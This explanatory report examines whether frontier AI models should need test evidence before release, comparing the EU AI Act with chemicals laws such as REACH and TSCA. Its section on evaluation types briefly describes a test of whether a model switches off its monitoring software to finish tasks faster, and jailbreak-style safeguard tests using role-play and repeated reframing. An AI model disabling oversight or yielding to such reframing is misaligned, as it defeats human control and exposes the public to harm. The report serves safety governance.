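# Making pre-deployment evaluation a condition of releasing frontier AI models

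## What it means to make test evidence a condition of release

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before offering them to customers. Much of this testing stays inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Some laws and many proposals would make test evidence a legal condition of release. Lawmakers must decide whether a developer should have to show test results before releasing a model, and what should happen if it has none or the results are bad. European chemicals law bars the sale of substances that lack the required data, a rule known as "no data, no market". That rule doesn't settle what to do about bad results, but arguments about AI often treat the two cases as one.

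### Models, tests and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that *could* have capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety. They say "could" because nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone has tested them. They leave out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because they think more targeted law suits those better. They also concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

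Pre-deployment evaluations test a frontier model before release, and they can address different questions. A capability test measures whether the model can do something dangerous. An evaluator might give it a program with a security flaw and check whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A behaviour test looks at what the model does when it acts on its own. The evaluator might check whether the model switches off the software that monitors it when doing so would let it finish a task sooner. In a safeguard test, people try to get forbidden help out of the model through role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questioning. A model may refuse at first but give in after the user reframes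 the request a few times.

Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its safeguards can suggest different levels of risk. For example, a model with alarming cyber skills may have excellent safeguards. A law that requires "test results" therefore leaves most of the requirement undefined unless it specifies which tests, and whether they apply to the bare model or to the product with its protections switched on.

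"Release" also needs a definition. Developers can release a model through a chatbot, through a programming interface that other companies' software can call, or by publishing its weights, the files that anyone can then download and run. A government enforcing the condition can order a company to shut off a chatbot, but it cannot practically recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a check before release is close to the only check on published weights.

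OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates three stages. In research, the company trains and tests a model inside sealed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, outsiders get access to it. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A release condition in the ordinary sense applies to the step from internal to external deployment. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the distinction between these two stages is unclear in practice, because paid testers and staff use models well before launch, and a company may never sell a model but use it to produce things that it does sell.

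### Five grades of strictness

People who favour "mandatory testing before release" may have any of five rules in mind.

| Rule | What the developer needs by the time of release | If the results are alarming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | A public account of its safety practices and test results | It may release, and the public can read why others might worry |
| Testing | Results from specified tests, kept on file | It may release, and may have to defend the decision later |
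| Submission | The same results, handed to an authority | It may release, and the authority knows what it is releasing |
| Examination | An outside evaluator's own tests of the model | It may release against the evaluator's advice |
| Approval | A yes from an authority | It may not release unless the authority is satisfied |

Under every rule except one requiring approval, a developer can still release a model with alarming test results, unless another law prevents it. Those rules determine who learns about the danger and when.

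According to Anthropic, California and New York already legally require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe the capabilities and risks of particular models. California's statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat California's choices in implementing it as important for AI governance well beyond the state. A rule that requires only publication can leave the developer to decide how thoroughly to test, so a company that tests lightly and reports this honestly may well comply.

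A testing rule sets a minimum standard. Anderljung and colleagues describe a version in which a supervisory authority enforces safety standards, including pre-deployment risk assessments, by fining or publicly naming developers that fall short. Because enforcement comes after the fact, an official might never read the test results for a model that causes no trouble. Developers have adopted voluntary rules that go further in one respect, by tying the decision to deploy to what the tests show. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, and its leadership may accept or reject the recommendations of the internal group that reviews the evidence, subject to oversight by a board committee.

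The EU, at least in outline, requires developers to submit test evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that EU rules require companies to explain in model reports why they are proceeding with deployment. This demands more than reporting scores, and it pushes developers towards what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

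OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for US federal law, is the clearest proposal for mandatory evaluation without a government veto. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend mitigations but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to disclose the findings and how it had responded to them. Such a rule would rely on embarrassment and later accountability to influence developers, since a company that overrode a government warning would struggle to defend its decision if the warning proved right.

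Under an approval system, a product stays off the market by default until an authority clears it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the US regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models. The aviation regulator certifies the design of an aircraft type and, separately, the manufacture of copies. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider the same approach for frontier AI, but lists measures they should pursue first. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern machine learning, called for an international authority modelled on drug control, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in 2023. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology and that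 a regulator without enough expertise could come under the industry's influence.

A power to block releases falls between examination and approval. Anthropic's framework would let the US government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. That power is much stronger than a recommendation but weaker than approval, because a developer could release a model unless officials acted to stop it, instead of having to wait for their permission.

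Most disputes over release conditions are about which of these rules is meant, and speakers do not always make this clear. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, describing in May 2026 a possible executive order under which models would reach the public after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". That would be approval, the strictest rule in the table. The president signed the order on 2 June, less than a month after Hassett's remarks, and the Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Miami Herald described it as less aggressive than the government "green light" Politico had reported in May. The signed order is weaker than even the mildest rule in the table. It provides for a voluntary framework through which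 developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it expressly declines to authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that frontier models should be rigorously tested, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The United States regulates these three products differently. Drugs and aircraft designs need government approval, but carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator relies mainly on recalls.

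Some of the disagreement is about timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a sequence of rules in which companies first share the results of their own tests, independent bodies later run tests too, and a regulator eventually decides whether to authorise deployment. Anthropic likewise allows that policymakers could begin with lighter requirements and tighten them as models advance and evaluators improve. OpenAI would introduce even its non-binding evaluation only once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to run it. People who agree that deployment should eventually require approval may therefore still disagree about whether to support a bill this year.

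### The working parts

Whatever its grade, a release condition also needs a trigger, a description of the evidence, an evaluator, a decision rule, a default for when nobody decides, and some provision for renewal. Two laws of the same grade can work very differently if they differ in these elements.

The trigger determines which models the rule covers. Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but only if the developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer knows these figures before it runs any safety tests. The June executive order instead has the director of the National Security Agency designate models by their cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark. That tracks the danger more closely, but it is somewhat circular,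 because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is one the government wants to test. The trigger also determines when assessment happens. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei proposed in November 2026 that risk assessments take place before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, which would put the checkpoint well before release.

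On evidence, Anthropic's list of risks includes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI assess the model's capabilities, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the remaining risk in the deployed system. Hinton's proposal would add evidence of expected benefits, as in drug regulation, where a serious side effect may be tolerable in a medicine that saves lives. None of the other proposals would ask the authority to weigh benefits in this way.

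The evaluator may be the developer, a private third party or the state. Anthropic would require at least one independent evaluator to publish a *review* of the developer's evaluations and risk reports, which is less work than running new tests on the model. OpenAI argues for a government evaluator because private firms lack resources such as classified intelligence about weapons and secure computers on which to use it.

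A decision rule converts evidence into an outcome. The draft bill that Anthropic took to US lawmakers in the autumn of 2026 contains an unusually concrete rule. The government could block a model that it found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. These thresholds are low for a catastrophe, but an "imminent" risk could be hard to establish, because tests measure what a model can do and provide little evidence of when somebody will misuse it. A rule can also allow outcomes between approval and refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a regulator that can respond to weak results by requiring more tests, stronger safeguards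 or further training.

The effect of a testing requirement also depends on what happens if the evaluator misses its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer deploy without penalty if CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware. Lawyers call this deemed clearance, meaning that a product may go on the market if the authority has not acted by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. Under the opposite default, models could not be released until the authority acted, so an understaffed authority would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Under either default, the evaluator's budget would determine much of the statute's practical effect.

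Renewal matters because developers keep changing models after launch and users keep finding ways to get more out of them. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat the risk assessment when significant new information about capabilities appears. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds at which a later version needs a new evaluation. If the threshold is too high, a developer can arrive at a very different model through small updates that never trigger a test, but a threshold that is too low makes evaluators spend their time on trivial revisions.

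### Why developers might prefer not to know

A release condition is meant to remove a firm's incentive to avoid testing. Suppose a company tests its model and finds that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company now has to build safeguards, may have to delay the launch, and holds a report that victims' lawyers will ask for if anything goes wrong. A competitor that never ran the test has no such report and no documented danger to fix. If knowing about a danger creates duties and liability while ignorance does not, a firm gains by not testing, and it gains most when it already suspects that the result would be bad. Negligence law reduces this advantage, since a court can hold a firm liable for a danger it should have discovered, but the victim must first show what a proper test would have found. A duty to publish whatever results exist could increase the advantage, because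 bad results would do a firm more harm once they were public. Under a release condition, a firm without test evidence may not release its model. Whether that is enough to make firms test depends on how they expect the authority to treat bad results, which a simple calculation can show.

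## How the rule "no data, no market" works for chemicals

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), lets a substance go on sale without requiring anyone to decide whether its test results are good or bad. REACH's *Article 5 No data, no market* (2006) prohibits companies from manufacturing a substance in the EU or placing it on the market there unless they have registered it, where the law requires registration. To register a substance, a company files a dossier of test data and safety information with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

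Article 5 covers manufacture as well as sale, so a company that makes a chemical only for use in its own factory may also have to register it. An AI rule with the same reach would apply to internal deployment, and perhaps to training. The duty to register starts only at one tonne a year for each manufacturer or importer. *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* explains that medicines, pesticides and some other products have their own laws and are wholly or partly exempt.

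### One substance, step by step

Suppose a company wants to make 150 tonnes a year of a new industrial solvent. The tonnage determines what the company has to find out about it. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* describes how each tonnage band adds to the requirements of the bands below it. Four annexes to the law list the required information, roughly as follows.

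| Yearly volume per company | Annex | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 tonne or more | VII | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, a mutation test in bacteria, acute toxicity by mouth, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 tonnes or more | VIII | Mutation tests in mammalian cells, a 28-day repeated-dose study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish |
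| 100 tonnes or more | IX | A 90-day repeated-dose study, a study of harm to the developing foetus, long-term toxicity to aquatic life |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | X | A foetal study in a second species, a fuller reproductive study and, in some cases, a cancer study |

At 150 tonnes, the solvent falls under Annexes VII, VIII and IX. Tonnage is a rough proxy for how much contact people will have with a substance. Like an AI model's training compute, it is a figure the company knows before testing. But *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* points out that tonnage doesn't reflect a substance's physical properties or how people use it. A few tonnes of a substance that workers spray all day could expose people more than thousands of tonnes that stay in sealed pipes.

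Instead of running every test on the list, the company can use results from a chemically similar substance (read-across) or argue that a test is unnecessary or technically impossible (waiving). Before running the long animal studies in Annexes IX and X, it has to submit a testing proposal. The overview article *REACH* explains that ECHA evaluates these proposals to prevent unnecessary animal testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the full text of REACH, lets the company register with the proposal in place of the result. The solvent can therefore go on sale before anyone has run its 90-day study, so "no data, no market" somewhat overstates the rule.

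Companies that make the same solvent must file jointly. A lead company submits the hazard data, and each member separately reports its own identity, uses and volumes. The members share the costs, and they may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals that someone has already done. The terms of sharing caused enough trouble that the European Commission issued a separate law on them, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016). Joint filing makes sense because a molecule is equally toxic whoever makes it, impurities aside. Two companies' AI models are not identical in this way, so each developer would have to produce its own evidence.

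After receiving the dossier, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete, meaning that the company has supplied every required element and paid the fee. The European Union's regulation expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. ECHA then assigns a registration number to a complete dossier. If the company hears no objection within the three weeks, it may start production. This is a deemed clearance, but missing the deadline matters little here because ECHA would only have confirmed that the dossier was complete.

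### Registration is not approval

A registration number shows that ECHA has received a complete dossier, not that ECHA considers the solvent safe, or even that a toxicologist at the agency has read the studies. A dossier could report that the solvent harms unborn animals at low doses and still pass the completeness check. *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* says that REACH is not a pre-marketing approval process in the strictest sense. REACH makes companies responsible for identifying the risks of their substances, demonstrating how people can use them safely, and passing the instructions on to customers. Registration is a submission rule, one of the five grades of release condition set out earlier.

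ECHA may examine the solvent's data later, in a compliance check. Its staff judge whether the studies, and the company's reasons for leaving any out, satisfy the annexes. If they don't, ECHA can order the company to supply what is missing. The solvent will normally be on sale by then, and ECHA has never done a compliance check on most dossiers.

Bad results can also lead to authorisation or restriction, which are separate procedures under the same law. Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. When the EU puts a substance on its authorisation list, it sets a date after which companies need permission for each particular use and must make the case for it. This is a full approval requirement, but it covers only a small group of substances already known to be hazardous. According to *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report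 on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a summary of ECHA's own report by the consultancy ChemRadar, the list of candidates for authorisation had 253 entries at the end of 2025. ECHA received about 230 applications in five years, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI) compounds.

To restrict a substance, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The EU can then limit or ban it. ChemRadar counts 14 restriction proposals between 2021 and 2025. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner against toxic chemicals, says that more than ten years can pass between the first steps to identify a dangerous substance and its restriction, according to El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026).

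Article 5, the "no data, no market" rule, makes companies produce evidence. The EU's powers to refuse come from authorisation and restriction, and companies don't need permission to sell substances that the authorities haven't singled out. Article 5 is therefore the wrong part of the law to cite as a precedent for a government veto over AI models.

### What makes the results comparable

REACH's annexes specify endpoints in advance. These are the defined effects that tests measure, such as skin irritation or acute toxicity. Specifying them helps officials compare two solvents, because "irritates the skin" should mean the same thing in both dossiers. A company can't drop a reproductive study because it would rather report on something else, although it may try to justify a substitute. Frontier AI has no agreed list of endpoints.

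Standard methods specify how to test each endpoint. The EU has its own regulation on test methods, and authorities generally accept tests that follow the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method (NAM)* notes. The OECD guideline for the 28-day study, for example, requires at least three groups of rodents that receive daily doses and an untreated control group, with at least five males and five females in each. The laboratory then examines the animals' blood and organs for damage. Another laboratory that follows the guideline should get a similar result, and if it doesn't, the two can compare what they did.

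New toxicity studies must also comply with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for running a laboratory. The laboratory must write the study plan before it starts and keep the raw data. Staff who weren't involved in the study audit it, and government inspectors visit the laboratory. The rules originated in the 1970s, after American officials found that commercial laboratories had been submitting unreliable and sometimes fabricated safety studies. They let an outsider reconstruct what happened and make it harder to invent or quietly discard results, but they can't make a badly chosen test informative.

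From 10 tonnes a year, the company also has to write a chemical safety report, which for a hazardous substance compares the danger with the exposure. Suppose rats in the solvent's 28-day study showed no harm at 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The company divides this dose by safety factors, perhaps 10 for the differences between rats and people, 5 for the differences among workers, and 6 because a working life is much longer than 28 days. These factors multiply to 300, so the company expects no effect on workers at 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day.

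The company then estimates how much of the solvent a worker absorbs in each use. If a worker who cleans metal parts with it absorbs 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day while wearing gloves, the ratio of exposure to the no-effect level is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 counts as adequate control. Without gloves, the same worker might absorb 0.3 milligrams, which gives a ratio of 1.5, so the company would have to specify gloves or better ventilation, or advise against the use. Even a very toxic substance can pass if exposure to it is low enough. But the company makes the exposure estimate itself, and unlike the rat study, that estimate depends on how customers will use the solvent.

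### The American default before and after 2016

The United States regulates new chemicals in nearly the opposite way. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each new chemical before anyone manufactures it, but sets no minimum list of tests. At least 90 days before it plans to start manufacturing, a company sends EPA a premanufacture notice with whatever safety data it already has.

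Under the original Act of 1976, the company could start when the notice period ended unless EPA had acted to stop or limit it. EPA could extend the period to 180 days, but if it had still not acted by then, the company was free to start. Because companies did not have to test their chemicals first, this default favored those that ran no tests. EPA needed some basis for thinking that a chemical might be risky before it could intervene, and a company without test results gave it very little evidence.

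Congress reversed the default in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA must now make a determination on every new chemical before a company can manufacture it. If EPA finds the chemical "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If EPA finds that the chemical "may present" such a risk, or has too little information to tell, it must issue an order restricting the chemical, for example by limiting releases into water or requiring protective equipment. The same principle applies to significant new uses of certain known chemicals, as National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) describes. The review period is still 90 days, but if EPA misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee and the company must keep waiting.

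According to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), EPA exceeded its 90-day review period in 2026, as in previous years, and also missed the 30-day deadline for low-volume chemical exemptions. Its backlog was 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down slightly from 584 in January. In roughly the first half of the year, it made 13 "not likely" findings, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. Every other completed review ended in a "may present" finding, which called for an order. Most chemicals that get through have conditions attached, so the new default has led to delays and restrictions much more than outright refusals.

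Witnesses at a Senate hearing in March 2026 gave different reasons why the system is slow. Richard Engler, a chemist speaking for an industry coalition, said that missing data was not the cause. He blamed ambiguous phrases in the 2016 Act, such as "may present unreasonable risk", which he said had led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, even biodegradable ones that meet the standard for its own list of safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year and that the agency couldn't carry out changes without more resources. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports both accounts. They could both be right, since a broad legal test adds to the work of a reduced staff.

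Republicans in both chambers drafted amendments in early 2026. Under the House draft, EPA would consider only the uses the company names, while current law also covers uses EPA can reasonably foresee. EPA could find that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if harm was more likely than not, and the agency's head would have to personally issue a statement on every late review, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). The Senate draft focused on new chemicals, according to Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). It would sort them into tiers and exempt some with low volumes or low expected releases. Freedhoff warned that it would let some chemicals enter the market without any EPA review, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*.

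Congress has passed neither draft. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that in September Congress postponed the amendments and extended EPA's expiring authority to collect fees from chemical companies only until 11 December 2026. Funding for EPA's decisions is still uncertain ten years after Congress told the agency to decide every case.

### What the European rule has produced

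REACH has made companies hand over an enormous amount of information. Before REACH, many substances on the European market had never needed registration. The EU phased in the duty to register, starting in 2010 with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances, and reaching the smallest volumes in 2018. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances*, which covers registrations up to 2014, calls the result the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history. The number of registered substances has since passed 20,000, which is fewer than the roughly 30,000 that *Chemical Reaction*, a 2008 article, expected REACH to cover.

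The collection has wide gaps, some of which the law itself created. For example, a company selling five tonnes a year can comply without studying whether its product causes cancer. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* found that only 19% of registered substances had data on every area of health concern, and that for 62% the information was limited to short-term exposure, allergy and genetic damage.

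Other gaps exist because companies fail to comply. In 2016 ECHA carried out 183 new compliance checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, so about 91% of the dossiers it checked were incomplete, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). The share across all registrations is probably lower, because ECHA tends to pick dossiers in which it suspects gaps.

Two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), checked dossiers more systematically. BMUV's *REACH Compliance* describes how they first screened 1,932 dossiers for substances made or imported in volumes of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, judging the entry for each important endpoint separately. At a workshop in 2018, BfR reported that on average 31% of these entries complied with the law, 32% did not, and the rest needed more analysis. For substances between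 100 and 1,000 tonnes, Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) found 31% compliant, at least 24% non-compliant and another 31% too complex to settle within the project. A non-compliant entry means that the data needed to tell whether the substance is dangerous are missing or inadequate.

The German results also suggest that quality was lost where companies departed from the standard tests, which they did for about 70% of the entries on average. BfR found that their read-across data or reasons for skipping a test were often insufficient. The OECD guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice make studies comparable only if companies run them. Because ECHA doesn't check quality at registration, a company could get onto the market with a weak argument for skipping an expensive test. The threat of exclusion got companies to file dossiers, but getting good data depended on someone reading them afterwards.

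ECHA has checked more registration dossiers over time. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, according to BfR's *Mind the Gap*, and the EU raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, and 34% of those for substances at 100 tonnes or more, as National Law Review (2025) reports. Between 2021 and 2025 it issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. ChemRadar's summary of an ECHA report still describes substantial non-compliance in many dossiers and a backlog in following up. An official notice about the same report, on the EU Transition Pathways website, also mentions improvements in dossier quality, so the checks seem to have helped.

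Corrections can take several years. The European Union's regulation gives ECHA up to a year from the start of a check to draft a decision. The company and the member states then comment, which can add about four months if they disagree. The company does not have to produce the missing study until after that, and ECHA then has to examine the result. Customers can keep buying the substance throughout. Such a delay may be tolerable for a chemical that stays in production for decades, but many AI models would be obsolete before the process finished.

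The cost to industry is harder to estimate. In 2003, before the law passed, the European Commission forecast direct costs to chemical companies of about €2.3 billion over 11 years. The forecast was for an earlier version of the text, and later costs depend heavily on how many tests companies manage to share or avoid. The costs also don't always fall on the companies that caused them. A company that ran every test properly in 2010 paid for them then, while a competitor with an incomplete dossier could put off the expense until ECHA noticed.

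In 2020 the European Commission announced a revision of REACH that would, among other things, make dossiers more compliant. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission will instead amend the technical annexes, which it can do without the full legislative procedure, and it could still use these amendments to increase the data requirements for low-tonnage substances. It appears to have dropped a plan to make companies register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics.

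The Commission has also promised stricter enforcement, particularly against imports. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for ministers, cites 2,603 recent inspections in 29 European countries. Nearly twenty years after the EU adopted "no data, no market", one in three substances in the imported mixtures that inspectors examined lacked the required registration.

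## What the EU AI Act requires before a model is placed on the market

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, but no authority has to accept the results before a model goes on sale. This resembles registration under REACH but is slightly more permissive, because the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, doesn't have to confirm that the evidence is complete. The developer may release a model unless the Commission intervenes, which it can do if it considers the model dangerous, perhaps even before launch.

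The Act's duties largely apply to models "placed on the market", which means supplied in the EU for the first time, whether or not users pay. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't regulate models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Internal use may also count as placing a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that don't affect people's rights are exempt, unless the model is among the most capable. A developer whose European staff start working with such a model may therefore have placed it on the market before any customer sees it.

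### The duties in the Act itself

Article 51 defines the models that face the strictest duties, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can add models trained with less compute if it considers them equally capable or influential. It is also reviewing the threshold, according to its guidance page. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

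Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notification may be due before training starts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission publishes a list of the models in the category.

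Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, including less capable ones. It requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer keeps this documentation on file and gives it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

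Article 55 adds the duties most relevant to pre-deployment evaluation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its wording. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that could come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The remaining duties concern cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents.

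A developer that released a systemic-risk model without evaluating it would very probably be in breach of Article 55 from the first day. The article sets no date for the evaluation, but this gives developers only a weak argument for testing a model after launch. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The duty to mitigate the risks of placing a model on the market would also make little sense if the work could begin after the launch.

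The same article requires developers to mitigate serious risks, so bad evaluation results have some legal weight. A developer that finds such a risk and releases the model without addressing it breaches this duty, even though it didn't need permission to release the model.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which spell out how developers can meet these duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, widely known as the AI Omnibus, which removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through binding legislation. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company following an official standard complies with the law. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but they could in principle follow it and still breach the Act,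 or depart from it and still comply.

The Commission's enforcement powers start with requests for information under Article 91. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a developer to:

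- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- mitigate a risk, if a Commission evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

Under the article, only a request for mitigation depends on an earlier evaluation. A request to withdraw a model just has to be "necessary and appropriate". The power to request compliance does not cover Article 55, so if a developer had skipped its evaluations, the Commission would have to use one of the other powers or a fine.

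A developer risks a fine under Article 101 if it ignores a request under Article 93, breaches its duties or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That means a maximum of €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

### A separate regime for high-risk uses

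The Act requires a form of pre-market approval for AI systems with particular uses, but not for general-purpose models. A system is a product built around one or more models, such as software that ranks job applicants. If the Act classes a system as high-risk, its provider has to check it against requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight before selling it. This check is called a conformity assessment.

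For job-ranking software and most other listed uses, the provider does this check itself. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, can't be sold without a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a government has authorised. The same applies to AI components of certain products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices. None of these requirements are in force yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

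The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for some of these third-party assessments, including those where one company makes both the system and its underlying model. The Office has to entrust the work to notified bodies. The Office's role is too narrow to amount to a licence for frontier developers. The rule for companies that make both system and model excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts, leaving mainly biometric systems. If a frontier developer sold face-recognition software based on its own model, the assessors would check the software but not whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

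### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting say they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warn that hundreds of models could cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

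A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces risk across its models. It must then "confirm" the Framework, or approve it through its own procedures, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. After confirming it, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

For each model, the company identifies the systemic risks that could arise. Under the Code, it must consider four categories (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and look for others. The company also writes scenarios of how each harm could happen, which gives the testers something specific to test.

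The company then runs evaluations for each risk and combines the results with other evidence, such as expert interviews and records of past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". Testers have to be at least as good at elicitation, or bringing out what the model can do, as the people who might misuse it. For example, if the scenario involves a criminal group that builds custom hacking tools around the model, the testers need comparable tools.

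Testers should also be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, because a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. This is presumably meant to prevent companies from rushing the tests in the last few days before a launch.

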